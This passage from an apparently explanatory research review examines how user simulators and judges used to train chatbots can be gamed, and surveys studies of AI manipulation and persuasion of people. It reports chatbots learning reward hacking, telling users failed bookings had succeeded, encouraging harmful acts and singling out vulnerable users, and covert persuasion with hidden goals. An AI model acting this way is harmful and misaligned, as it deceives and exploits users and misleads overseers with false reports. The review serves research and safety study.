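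However, the fine-tuned simulator exaggerated the benefit of training with plain role-playing. With that simulator, the assistant trained this way scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, but it had no detectable advantage with people. The people worked only on writing tasks, which may explain part of the difference. The assistant may also have learned to exploit the two judges, which scored both the training conversations and these tests. If a strategy exploits a judge, it can keep scoring well with a new simulator and the same judge but still fail with people.

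### Combining simulators

If two simulators make different errors, a mixture of them may resemble people better than either does alone. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested this with some of the 24 simulators they studied in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They had a language model describe the user's behavior in each conversation, sorted similar descriptions into 500 groups, and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group. The gap is zero if the proportions are identical, and it was 0.028 between two sets of real users.

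For coding conversations, the gap was 0.246 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.248 for GPT-5.4. Choosing one of the two at random for each conversation reduced it to 0.226, which is still far from human. Combining simulators that behaved alike did not help.

Like domain randomization, mixing simulators reduces the average reward for a trick that works on only one of them. If a phrase adds 10 points with one simulator and none with the other, it adds 5 on average. But the simulators also write differently, so a policy might learn to use the phrase only with the simulator it works on. Mixing also halves the reward for finding a human weakness that only one of the simulators has, although the policy can still find it.

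### When the simulator games its own training

Fine-tuning usually teaches a simulator to predict the exact words a person wrote, although they could have said many other things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead rewarded the simulator for replies that could pass for the person's own. A language model compared each simulated reply with the real one and judged which was more likely to be human. When people made the same judgment about replies in chat conversations, they picked the simulated one 57% of the time, up from 49% before this training.

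A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the higher figure suggests that the simulator matched people's idea of a human reply better than the real replies did. Wang and colleagues had seen the same effect with their judge model in early experiments, so they capped the reward for seeming human, but this did not entirely prevent it.

A simulator in training is itself a policy, so it can exploit whatever scores it. In *OdysSim*, a model learning to simulate people announced a perfect friendship score in up to a quarter of cases. A penalty curbed this, but the model's short, empty replies needed a different remedy. To address these, the researchers stopped subtracting points for each mistake and rewarded replies that resembled real ones in length and wording.

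*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* presents UserLM-2.0, a simulator trained against a judge, which is a small model trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. When the judge was left unchanged, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing longer messages over fewer turns. The developers therefore retrained the judge every 25 steps, using the simulator's latest conversations along with older ones.

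To check the result, they used three other detectors and counted a conversation as natural if at least one failed to flag it. With the retrained judge, 71.8% of conversations passed, compared with 11.3% with the fixed judge. With no reward for naturalness, 42.0% passed, so using the fixed judge lowered the pass rate.

A simulated user should also convey what the user wants. In 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations, it sounded natural, covered at least 80% of the request, ended the conversation itself and avoided basic faults such as copying its instructions. The best earlier simulator, the fine-tuned one from Suh and colleagues, met this standard in 14.1% of its conversations, and real conversations met it 80.2% of the time.

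Even so, UserLM-2.0 has habits that a specialized detector can spot. A detector trained only to recognize its conversations gave them, on average, a 9.4% chance of being real. The corresponding figure before reinforcement learning was 25.3%, so by this stricter test the training made the simulator easier to recognize. An assistant trained against UserLM-2.0 for long enough might also find such habits, as the LOGIGEN agent may have done with its simulated customer.

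### Simulating difficult users

Since role-playing simulators tend to be too cooperative, researchers have tried making them harder to deal with. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated unclear customers by replacing about 40% of the sentences in the customers' replies with a note that they were inaudible. On retail tasks, an agent trained with clear customers succeeded 53.9% of the time with clear customers and 41.2% with unclear ones. Training an agent with unclear customers didn't improve on this, as it succeeded with them 39.2% of the time. A new training method that gave credit for individual turns did help on another set of tasks, so the lack of improvement came partly from the training, not only from the simulated customers.

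Phan and colleagues trained their simulator, MIMESIS, to show 13 difficult behaviors found in real conversations, such as refusing to clarify a request or gradually changing its demands. They then trained one agent with MIMESIS as the user and another with GPT-5.5. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine simulators that were new to both agents, averaging 29.5 points to the other's 26.1. Phan and colleagues did not report testing either agent with people. Suh's results show that gains with an unfamiliar simulator may not carry over to people.

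### Tracking what the user believes

A language model that plays a user has no separate record of what the user believes, so the user's stated beliefs can change for no reason. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) adds such a record. Its simulated person has a network of related beliefs, each with a probability. For example, if the person believes that short videos reduce people's attention span, they are more likely to believe that social media makes people stupid. A language model splits each incoming message into separate claims, and each claim raises or lowers the probability of the beliefs it concerns. The language model then writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

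Moore and colleagues tested simulated people with a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". Compared with its response to GPT-5's arguments, an ordinary role-playing model changed its belief by 7.6 points more on a 100-point scale, while the belief-tracking simulator changed its belief by 6.9 points less. Among six persuaders, the repetitive one ranked second with the role-playing model and last with the belief-tracking simulator. A policy trained against the role-playing model could therefore learn that bare assertion works better than argument. The researchers assumed that bare assertion would not work on people, but did not test this.

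The belief tracker is less convincing as a model of particular people. A language-model judge rated its conversations about as human-like as real ones, at 81.3 and 80.0 out of 100 respectively. The role-playing model scored 64.7. But when the researchers started both simulators from real people's beliefs and compared the outcomes with those of similar people, the simulators' average errors were almost equal, at 0.143 and 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1.

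The designers also decided which of logic, emotion and authority would sway each simulated person. Some respond only to authority, although messages that relied more on authority tended to be less persuasive to the 32 human participants. The simulator leaves out trust and threats to a person's identity. A policy trained against it could not learn to exploit either, so a test for manipulation could give false reassurance.

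### When an imperfect simulator is good enough

Some policies trained on quite crude simulated users work with people. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask useful questions before it generates an image. The simulated user had a full description of a photograph, but its opening request left out up to 15 details. It answered the assistant's questions but volunteered nothing else, and the assistant earned a reward for each missing detail that appeared in its final description. In simulation, training raised the share of recovered details from 27.7% to 78.2%.

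In a preregistered study, 76 people tried to recreate photographs over 456 rounds, half with the trained assistant and half with the untrained one. They wrote their own requests and could stop answering questions at any time. With the trained assistant, they answered 2.81 questions per round instead of 4.90, and the final images resembled the photographs more closely. They also finished sooner, even though the questions and answers were longer.

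The simulator modeled patience inaccurately. Pranav M R and colleagues had also trained an assistant with simulated users who stopped answering after a random number of questions. That assistant recovered 65.9% of the details from impatient simulated users, while the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%. Real people's patience seemed to depend on the assistant, since they stopped earlier when it asked better questions.

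This error did little damage, probably because the simulator only had to answer factual questions about a picture, much as a person looking at it would, and the reward depended on the details recovered, not on whether the user was pleased. In research on manipulation, the user's reaction is often the reward, so errors in that reaction directly affect what the policy learns. The study also compared the trained assistant only with its untrained version, so a better simulator might have helped more. Still, it shows that researchers can't dismiss a strategy as a false alarm just because the policy learned it with a simulator that was unrealistic in some respects.

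### Rare weaknesses and misuse

A simulator that resembles the average user may still lack the weaknesses that matter. Suppose 2% of real customers would stay if a chatbot said it was lonely, and a simulator imitates the other 98% perfectly but never stays. A judge sees one real and one simulated reaction to the plea and has to pick the real one. Even the best possible judge would be right only 51% of the time, because it would have to guess whenever the real customer didn't stay. A reward for passing as human would therefore do almost nothing to correct the omission, which would also barely affect the User-Sim Index.

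Suh and colleagues note that a simulator has to stay realistic as training changes the assistant's behavior, and they suggest that retraining the simulator might help. But retraining it on more logs from well-behaved chatbots would not add the missing examples of how people react to manipulation.

A more faithful simulator also makes it easier for a policy to learn to manipulate people. Many of the tricks a policy learns from a flawed simulator will fail with people, and correcting the flaws removes that protection. Adding realistic lonely users would help researchers find out whether a chatbot learns to exploit loneliness, but a company could use the same simulated users to train a chatbot to do so. Such training would not cost much, since UserLM-2.0's developers have released the model and estimate that 100 usable conversations cost about 11 cents.

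*OdysSim* lists possible misuses of its models, including tailored manipulation and the training of systems that hold people's attention at the expense of their welfare. Its developers try to limit misuse through research-oriented licensing and written guidance. Moore and colleagues recommend that anyone who optimizes a persuader against a simulated person restrict its strategies, test it for deception and keep people in charge. All these safeguards depend on the cooperation of whoever does the training.

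## Testing strategies found in simulation on human participants

No matter how good a simulator is, researchers have to test a strategy on people to find out whether it works on them. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a model to human choices, trained an attacker to exploit the model, and then tested the attacker on new people.

### An attacker trained on a model of human choices

Their first experiment used the two-button game from the Choice Engineering Competition, with 25 rewards on each button.

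1. The researchers took records of 484 people who had played the game without this attacker. They fitted a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the game so far and uses it to predict the player's next choice.
2. They froze the network and trained an attacker against it by reinforcement learning. Before each choice the attacker decided which buttons would pay out, and it earned a reward whenever the network chose the target button.
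3. They had 157 new people play against the attacker online. The network no longer made the choices. It only updated its summary after each choice a person made, and the attacker used that summary to place the next rewards.

People chose the target button 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the network. If players would choose each button half the time without steering, the attacker's effect was 26.4 points in simulation and 20 points on people, a transfer ratio of 0.76 (20/26.4). The 50% baseline is an assumption, because no comparison group played with randomly placed rewards.

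Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the effect shrank partly because the new players came from a different population. The optimizer's curse may also have contributed. The researchers trained attackers with 18 combinations of settings, checked each at nine points in training, and kept the one that did best against the network. Each check used 2,000 simulated games, so luck had little effect on the choice, but choosing by performance against the network still favors an attacker that exploits the network's errors.

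The winning attacker first rewarded the target button several times in a row. Once a player settled on it, the attacker used up the other button's rewards when the player was unlikely to press that button. If the player pressed the other button, the attacker briefly rewarded the target more often. This attacker did about as well as RaCaS, whose designers relied on their own insight into people.

The researchers also trained an attacker against simulated Q-learners. It led the Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but the network fitted to people chose it only 58.1% of the time. The researchers did not test this attacker on people, so we don't know how well it would have done. More worryingly, the attacker that led people to choose the target 70% of the time managed only 55.2% with a Q-learner, so researchers who had checked it only against Q-learners would have thought it nearly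 harmless.

### Provoking mistakes and exploiting trust

In the second experiment, participants saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for nine out of ten and hold back for the rest. The attacker could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about how a participant was doing. It had trained on a model of 770 people who saw the shapes in random order. It put more of the rare shapes, where participants had to hold back, toward the end, when people made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people didn't become alert to them.

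The 139 people who faced this attacker made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 among those given a random order. The difference is modest, and the two groups did not play at the same time, so other differences between them could have contributed. The researchers also left out anyone who made 32 or more errors, which may have removed some of the most susceptible people.

In the third experiment, a trust game, the participant received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send any part of it to a partner. The partner received three times that amount and decided how much to send back. For 209 participants, the partner was an attacker trained to earn as much as it could. It returned a large share at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It learned to win people's trust and then exploit it without being programmed to do so. It earned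 significantly more than a partner that repaid at random.

A second attacker, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, played with 155 people and left a significantly smaller gap than random repayment did. Both attackers did slightly worse with people than with the model.

Dezfouli and colleagues warn that their method depends on extrapolation. They fitted each model to people who were not under attack, so an attacker may push the model into situations those people never faced, where its predictions will be poor. They kept their networks very small to limit this problem. They also propose testing an attacker on people, refitting the model with the results added, and repeating, which they expect to converge in many cases. For a manipulative chatbot, though, each repetition would expose more people to manipulation.

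Transfer to people was also easier in these games than it would be in a conversation. The attacker had only a few possible moves at each step, and the model was fitted to data from people playing the same game. A chatbot can say almost anything, so training can take it much further from the human data.

Averages from these games also hide differences between people. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analyzed manipulation in the two-button and space-bar tasks and classified 36% of people as resistant. People's behavior before the manipulation predicted how susceptible they were, with a correlation of −0.60.

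### Do images that fool vision models also sway people?

An adversarial image is a picture with small changes calculated to make a neural network mislabel it, for example by calling a cat a dog. Vision researchers have tested whether such changes affect people too.

For *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed changes to images that fooled ten networks at once, because such changes are more likely to also fool an unfamiliar network. They showed the images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. As a control, they turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the image, which alters the image by the same amount but has almost no effect on networks. People made more mistakes with the adversarial version than with the control. When neither answer option was right, they tended to choose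 the one the changes were designed to produce.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) appear to report the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They estimate that the adversarial changes raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points. People generally recognized the pictures correctly when they had unlimited time.

Veerabadran and colleagues then looked for subtler effects without a time limit. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as an omelet. To a network, one version looked more like a cat and the other more like a truck. Participants had to say which looked more like a cat, or which more like a truck. With the smallest changes, they chose the version the networks would choose 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This effect was real, but it took hundreds of participants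 to detect. A network that had played no part in designing the changes chose that version 85.3% of the time. The transfer ratio is therefore 2 points above chance divided by 35.3, or about 0.06.

Whether image changes designed using a neural network also fool people depends heavily on the network. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared an ordinary network with networks trained to resist adversarial images. Changes designed using the ordinary network hardly affected people, but changes of the same size designed using a resistant network made them mislabel the picture about 90% of the time. When the changes were aimed at a particular label, people chose it from a list of nine 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Each picture appeared for 0.2 seconds, and showing it for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

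These changes were much larger than the smallest ones Veerabadran and colleagues used, so the two studies don't conflict. People were still harder to fool than the resistant networks, since it took changes about twice as strong to disrupt their answers equally. But the comparison with the ordinary network supports the concern that fixing a simulator's defects makes the strategies found in it more effective on people.

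Researchers disagree about how much people and ordinary neural networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can predict how a machine will label adversarial images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features, such as color, when people have only a few labels to choose from. With better controls, agreement fell to near chance. A persuasion trial could have a similar problem if participants can guess what the researchers expect from the available answers.

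### Persuasion trained on people's reactions

Researchers can also fit a model to people's reactions to persuasive messages and use it to choose what a chatbot says. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked people in the UK how far they agreed with a political opinion, had a chatbot try to persuade them, and asked again. They used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

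The researchers tested chatbots with the reward model on new participants and compared them with the same chatbots without it. For two openly available Llama models, the reward model increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. For commercial models such as GPT-4.5, the average gain was only 0.6 points, and their drafts may have been too similar for the choice between them to matter. Training the Llama models to imitate successful earlier conversations added 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

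A model fitted to people's reactions can therefore find replies that work better on other people. But choosing among a dozen drafts is a very small search, so the reward model's errors had little opportunity to affect which reply was chosen. A policy trained against it for thousands of steps might learn to exploit those errors. The study also raises a concern about manipulation, because the methods that made chatbots more persuasive made their claims less accurate.

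The most persuasive instruction in that study was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach against skilled human persuaders. Elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control conversation, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more.

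AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate. Ratings that a simulated user gives as soon as a conversation ends don't measure this decline.

Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they thought the other side had lied, so asking people is a poor way to find out whether a chatbot misled them.

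### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

An experiment with real people can also have a reality gap, because participants agree to conversations they might never have in daily life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured this gap with 3,160 people. They gave one group a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

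On a two-option question about the policy, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. On a more detailed measure, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations.

The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, whereas the open conversation was about nothing else, so the result doesn't mean that an open argument is 21 times as persuasive as a covert one of the same length. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

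Chatbots may have more opportunities for other kinds of manipulation. A companion chatbot trained to keep people talking can try a tactic every time someone says goodbye, whether or not a political subject comes up. The experiment is strong evidence about covert political persuasion through an everyday chatbot, but weaker evidence about manipulation involving loneliness or spending.

### More manipulative tactics do not always mean larger effects

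In nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues counted the manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies and measured their effects on people. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. One version of the chatbot had a covert goal and was told to use particular tactics, such as guilt, fear or false urgency. Another had a covert goal but was told not to deceive people or invent facts. A control group read information cards that also favored one side.

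In the public policy studies, 30.3% of the chatbot's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs, signed a petition or gave up part of their bonus. In the finance studies, more people became surer of a view they already held when the chatbot had these instructions, and in the health studies, more people switched sides.

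The type of tactic may matter more than the number of tactics used. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them in conversations that maligned others or sowed doubt about the world around them. But these are only correlations. The chatbot may have appealed to guilt when a person was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

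The researchers also generated conversations with simulated participants, and these contained more manipulative tactics than the conversations with real people. Testing in simulation could therefore overstate how often a chatbot tries to manipulate people and misjudge whether it succeeds.

Because the control group read cards, the studies can't fully separate the effect of a covert goal from the effect of talking with any chatbot. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, included a neutral chatbot for comparison. They gave 233 people imaginary financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking with one of three chatbots. The table shows how often they switched to a harmful option:

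| Chatbot | Financial problems | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The study's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal.)

The hidden goal had a large effect, but adding the tactics had no detectable further effect. Each combination of chatbot and type of problem had only about 40 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The tactics may also have made some people suspicious. Among people given financial problems, 28.9% of those whose chatbot also had the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose chatbot had only the hidden goal.

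Many people switched to a harmful option even with the neutral chatbot, which was trying to help them, so the 61.4% cannot all be attributed to manipulation.

### How to design a trial

Suppose a chatbot has learned to keep simulated customers from canceling a subscription, and researchers want to know whether this would work on people. They could give participants $2 and a made-up subscription that costs a few cents, and let them cancel whenever they like. They would randomly assign participants to cancel with an ordinary button, through the original chatbot, or through the chatbot trained in simulation.

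The group with the button shows how many people stay anyway. The original chatbot is the more important comparison, because it shows what training against the simulator added. If R is the share of real participants who stay and S is the share of simulated ones, the transfer ratio is:

(R with trained chatbot − R with original chatbot) / (S with trained chatbot − S with original chatbot)

If training raises S from 20% to 50% and R from 20% to 26%, the ratio of the gains is 6/30, or 0.2. The chatbot has learned something that works on people, but four fifths of its apparent gain was specific to the simulator. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 6-point gain is about 2 to 10 points, so the ratio could be from about 0.1 to 0.3. With 200 in each group, the researchers couldn't rule out a ratio of zero.

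Researchers should measure the simulated gain in new conversations. They should also preregister the trial by publishing the outcome they will measure, the number of participants and the method of analysis before they collect data. Otherwise they could try several outcomes and report the one that transferred best. The plan should specify when they will measure the outcome, since an effect may fade within months, and how they will count people who quit. A tactic that drives half the participants away could look successful if the analysis included only those who remained.

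Researchers also need to test some strategies that had no effect in simulation, such as asking twenty tedious questions, because these may still affect people. They should report the effect on people directly, since calculating the transfer ratio would mean dividing by a number close to zero. Choosing some of these strategies at random would help to estimate how often the simulator misses a real effect.

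A high ratio doesn't prove that a strategy works on people and the simulator for the same reason, as o3's similar success rates with people and with a rational program showed. To isolate the suspected tactic's effect, another group could receive the same facts without it. Elsayed and colleagues used a similar control when they turned their pattern upside down to separate its effect from that of damaging the picture.

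### Stakes, consent and debriefing

The outcome should be harmless even if the manipulation works. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the charities, funds and food supplements were all invented, and participants seemed to risk losing at most a small bonus. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary problems and screened out people whose physical or mental health might have made the experiment distressing. Real money, even a few cents, gives participants more reason to choose carefully than an imaginary problem does.

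Consent is difficult because people who know exactly which tactic to expect may resist it. Researchers can still tell participants beforehand that they will talk with an AI that may try to influence them and may say untrue things. Participants should be able to stop at any time without losing their payment. An ethics committee should review the plan, as one did for Dezfouli et al. and for Akbulut et al.

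Afterwards, researchers should explain what the chatbot was trying to do and correct anything false that it said. Akbulut and colleagues used a video and a written explanation, followed by a required quiz. Some evidence suggests that corrections work. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Arguing for a theory increased people's belief in it, but a later correction reversed the effect. Researchers can measure the belief again after the debriefing and offer more help if it hasn't returned to its earlier level. A correction may help someone who has become attached to a chatbot less, because attachment doesn't depend only on a false claim.

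### Harms that researchers cannot ethically test

Researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot could talk someone into giving up their savings, stopping a necessary medicine, cutting off their family or hurting themselves. If the manipulation worked, debriefing might come too late. They also shouldn't spend months making someone dependent on a chatbot to see whether it can be done. Children and people in a mental health crisis may also be unable to give meaningful consent to a trial.

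These limits exclude some of the people and situations that matter most. Screening protects vulnerable people, but it also means the results may not apply to them. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the subjects their studies did not cover.

Researchers can't simply scale up results from harmless versions. Someone who gives up 40 cents to please a chatbot may be much more careful with $40,000. But a person who is frightened or lonely may be easier to influence than a paid participant with nothing at stake. A small effect in a harmless trial therefore doesn't rule out a larger one in a dangerous situation.

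Researchers can sometimes test a manipulative tactic without exposing anyone to more manipulation than before, by removing it from a product that already uses it. If a companion app answers every goodbye with a promise of "one more thing", its developer could give a random half of its users a plain farewell instead. Comparing how long the two groups stay would measure the tactic's effect. This method requires the developer's cooperation, and it can't test a strategy that so far exists only in a simulator.

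## Simulated manipulation as an existence proof and as a forecast

When a strategy is too harmful to try on people, a simulation may be the only evidence about it. Suppose a companion chatbot, trained on simulated users' ratings, learns to discourage people from seeing their friends. Researchers might draw any of four conclusions, and the ones lower in the table generally need more evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
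|---|---|
| Training finds the manipulation if users reward it | A training run in which the behavior appears, compared with the same chatbot before training |
| Real people reward it | Ratings or choices from real people |
| The effect has a certain size | Measurements on people like the chatbot's users, with a comparison group |
| It will occur in deployed systems | Knowledge of the rewards, safeguards and users of real products, and ideally records of what those products do |

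A simulation alone can establish the claim in the top row. It is then an existence proof, which shows that something can happen under stated conditions. The claim in the bottom row is a forecast, and it can be false even if the claims in the other rows are true. For example, it might be that people reward a chatbot for isolating them but no company trains on their ratings.

### Training on simulated approval

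Williams and colleagues trained chatbots in four settings. In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as gambling or a temptation to steal, and wanted support. In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed with an error the user couldn't see. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking or stop taking their medicine. In the political setting, users asked questions that revealed their opinions.

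After simulated users rated the replies, the researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both, then repeated the process with new conversations. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with safety training. The same model supplied the ratings in every setting except advice.

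Before training, the chatbot was almost entirely harmless, except in some advice conversations. Harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and violence. The booking chatbot told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or suggested that they might not want to travel after all. The advice chatbot left out the risks, and simulated users took the harmful action much more often. The political chatbot agreed with even the most extreme views.

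In these runs, every user rewarded the harmful behavior. The researchers then divided the therapy users into vulnerable ones, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others, who wanted sound advice. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while advising the rest appropriately. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

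Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety training data did little, even when it made up to 75% of the total. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

### What the researchers built in

The instructions for the simulated users contained much of what the chatbot later exploited. In the overspending version of the therapy setting, they stated that a vulnerable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The booking instructions stated that the user dislikes errors, and the political ones that the user prefers replies that match their ideology. In the advice setting, users who did the harmful thing always had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. Williams and colleagues call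 this last arrangement unrealistic, along with a booking tool that keeps failing and the assumption that everyone who seeks therapy-like help would reward harmful encouragement.

The chatbot also had help finding its tactics. In the main experiment with 2% vulnerable users, it could read notes about each user, and the researchers had asked for notes that portrayed the vulnerable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In the booking setting, its instructions included a statement that users wouldn't know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it.

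The experiment therefore assumes that users reward manipulation, so it can't be evidence that they do. But the instructions did not determine everything the chatbot did. It found the rewarded behavior only through chance variation in its replies, despite safety training that worked against it, and the researchers had not expected the behavior to emerge so readily. No one instructed the chatbot to treat two kinds of user differently, or to switch from lying to discouragement when a filter removed the lies. In exploratory runs with conversations of up to ten turns, training was unstable and produced no more harmful behavior than training on one or two turns, so rewarding manipulation doesn't guarantee that training will fully exploit the reward.

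### Is a small minority enough?

Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter even if the simulated users are unlike most people. If a small share of real users reward harmful replies, a chatbot could learn to find those users and behave well with everyone else. This argument assumes much less about people, but it also requires the chatbot to recognize the vulnerable users.

Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and the chatbot can't tell them apart from the rest. Vulnerable users rate the chatbot higher after a harmful reply, and everyone else rates it lower. Because there are 49 other users for every vulnerable one, the average rating rises only if the gain is more than 49 times the loss. On a scale from 1 to 10 the largest possible gain is 9 points, so the loss would have to be below 0.2 points. Now suppose that 90% of vulnerable users and 5% of the others mention being lonely.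 About 27% of the users who mention it are vulnerable, and harmful replies to this group raise the average rating if the gain is more than about 2.7 times the loss.

Further experiments tested how clear the cue has to be. In one, the notes differed only in saying that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target users who liked red even faster than it had learned to target gullible users. In another, the two kinds of user began with identical information, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. But half of the users in these experiments were vulnerable, so none of the experiments combined a rare vulnerability with a faint cue, which may be the usual situation for a real chatbot. A real chatbot that remembers months of conversation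 may, however, have far better cues than one or two messages.

A chatbot can also please a minority of users by changing its behavior toward everyone, if this loses little approval from the others. Zhang and colleagues' chatbot did this when it could not tell which simulated users wanted validation. A minority can therefore affect training even if the chatbot doesn't target them, although the harm is then easier to notice.

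The argument also depends on how much of the training data comes from the minority. Training on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations may have given vulnerable users disproportionate influence. If all their conversations were among the best rated, and the researchers selected from a single pool of all conversations, 2% of users could supply almost a third of the thumbs-up examples. In a real product, their influence would depend on how often they press the thumbs-up button.

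Whether such a minority exists depends on how real people behave, and Williams and colleagues mention several reasons to expect one. Some people like to hear that they are right, and some rate a reply before its bad effects appear. Others may reward harmful replies on purpose. The booking setting doesn't require a vulnerable minority, since anyone who can't see that a booking failed might thank the chatbot for making it. It is the most convincing of the four settings in this respect, although real customers would eventually find out and might stop trusting the chatbot.

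The researchers also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing real evaluators that wrong answers were right. They consider this a conservative estimate of what would happen with users, because a model usually knows nothing about the evaluator and can't tailor its tactics. But failing to spot an error in code is quite different from rewarding a chatbot that encourages one's addiction. The experiment supports the claim that people reward some kinds of deception, but it is weaker evidence about the therapy setting.

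A small minority of a large user base is still many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience in spring 2025 at 500 million people a week, and 2% of that would be 10 million. Audience size affects how much harm a targeted tactic would do, but it isn't evidence that the tactic exists.

### Recommenders that change what people want

A system can also raise its reward by changing people's tastes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes shifted as they used a recommender. Based on an economic theory, the simulation had users adopt tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy more easily. The researchers represented tastes as angles and started everyone near 130 degrees. They made users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees choose more predictably, so a recommender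 could get more engagement from people whose tastes had moved there.

One recommender maximized immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time. A third did the same but also earned a reward for showing items that suited two other sets of tastes: the users' original ones, and those they would have developed with random recommendations. The researchers evaluated all three by the value of the chosen items under each set of tastes:

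| Recommender trained for | Value by current tastes (engagement) | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement and the other two tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement moved users' tastes into one small region. Users engaged more, but with items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. No one had programmed the recommender to change tastes. The recommender trained for immediate engagement caused a weaker shift in the same direction, so planning ahead made the problem worse but was not its only cause.

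Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that this may not happen in real settings. The comparison between recommenders is still informative because all of them faced the same users. It supports the claim that if tastes can shift, and some tastes produce more engagement than others, a system that maximizes long-term engagement may learn to shift them. It provides no evidence about how easily real tastes shift.

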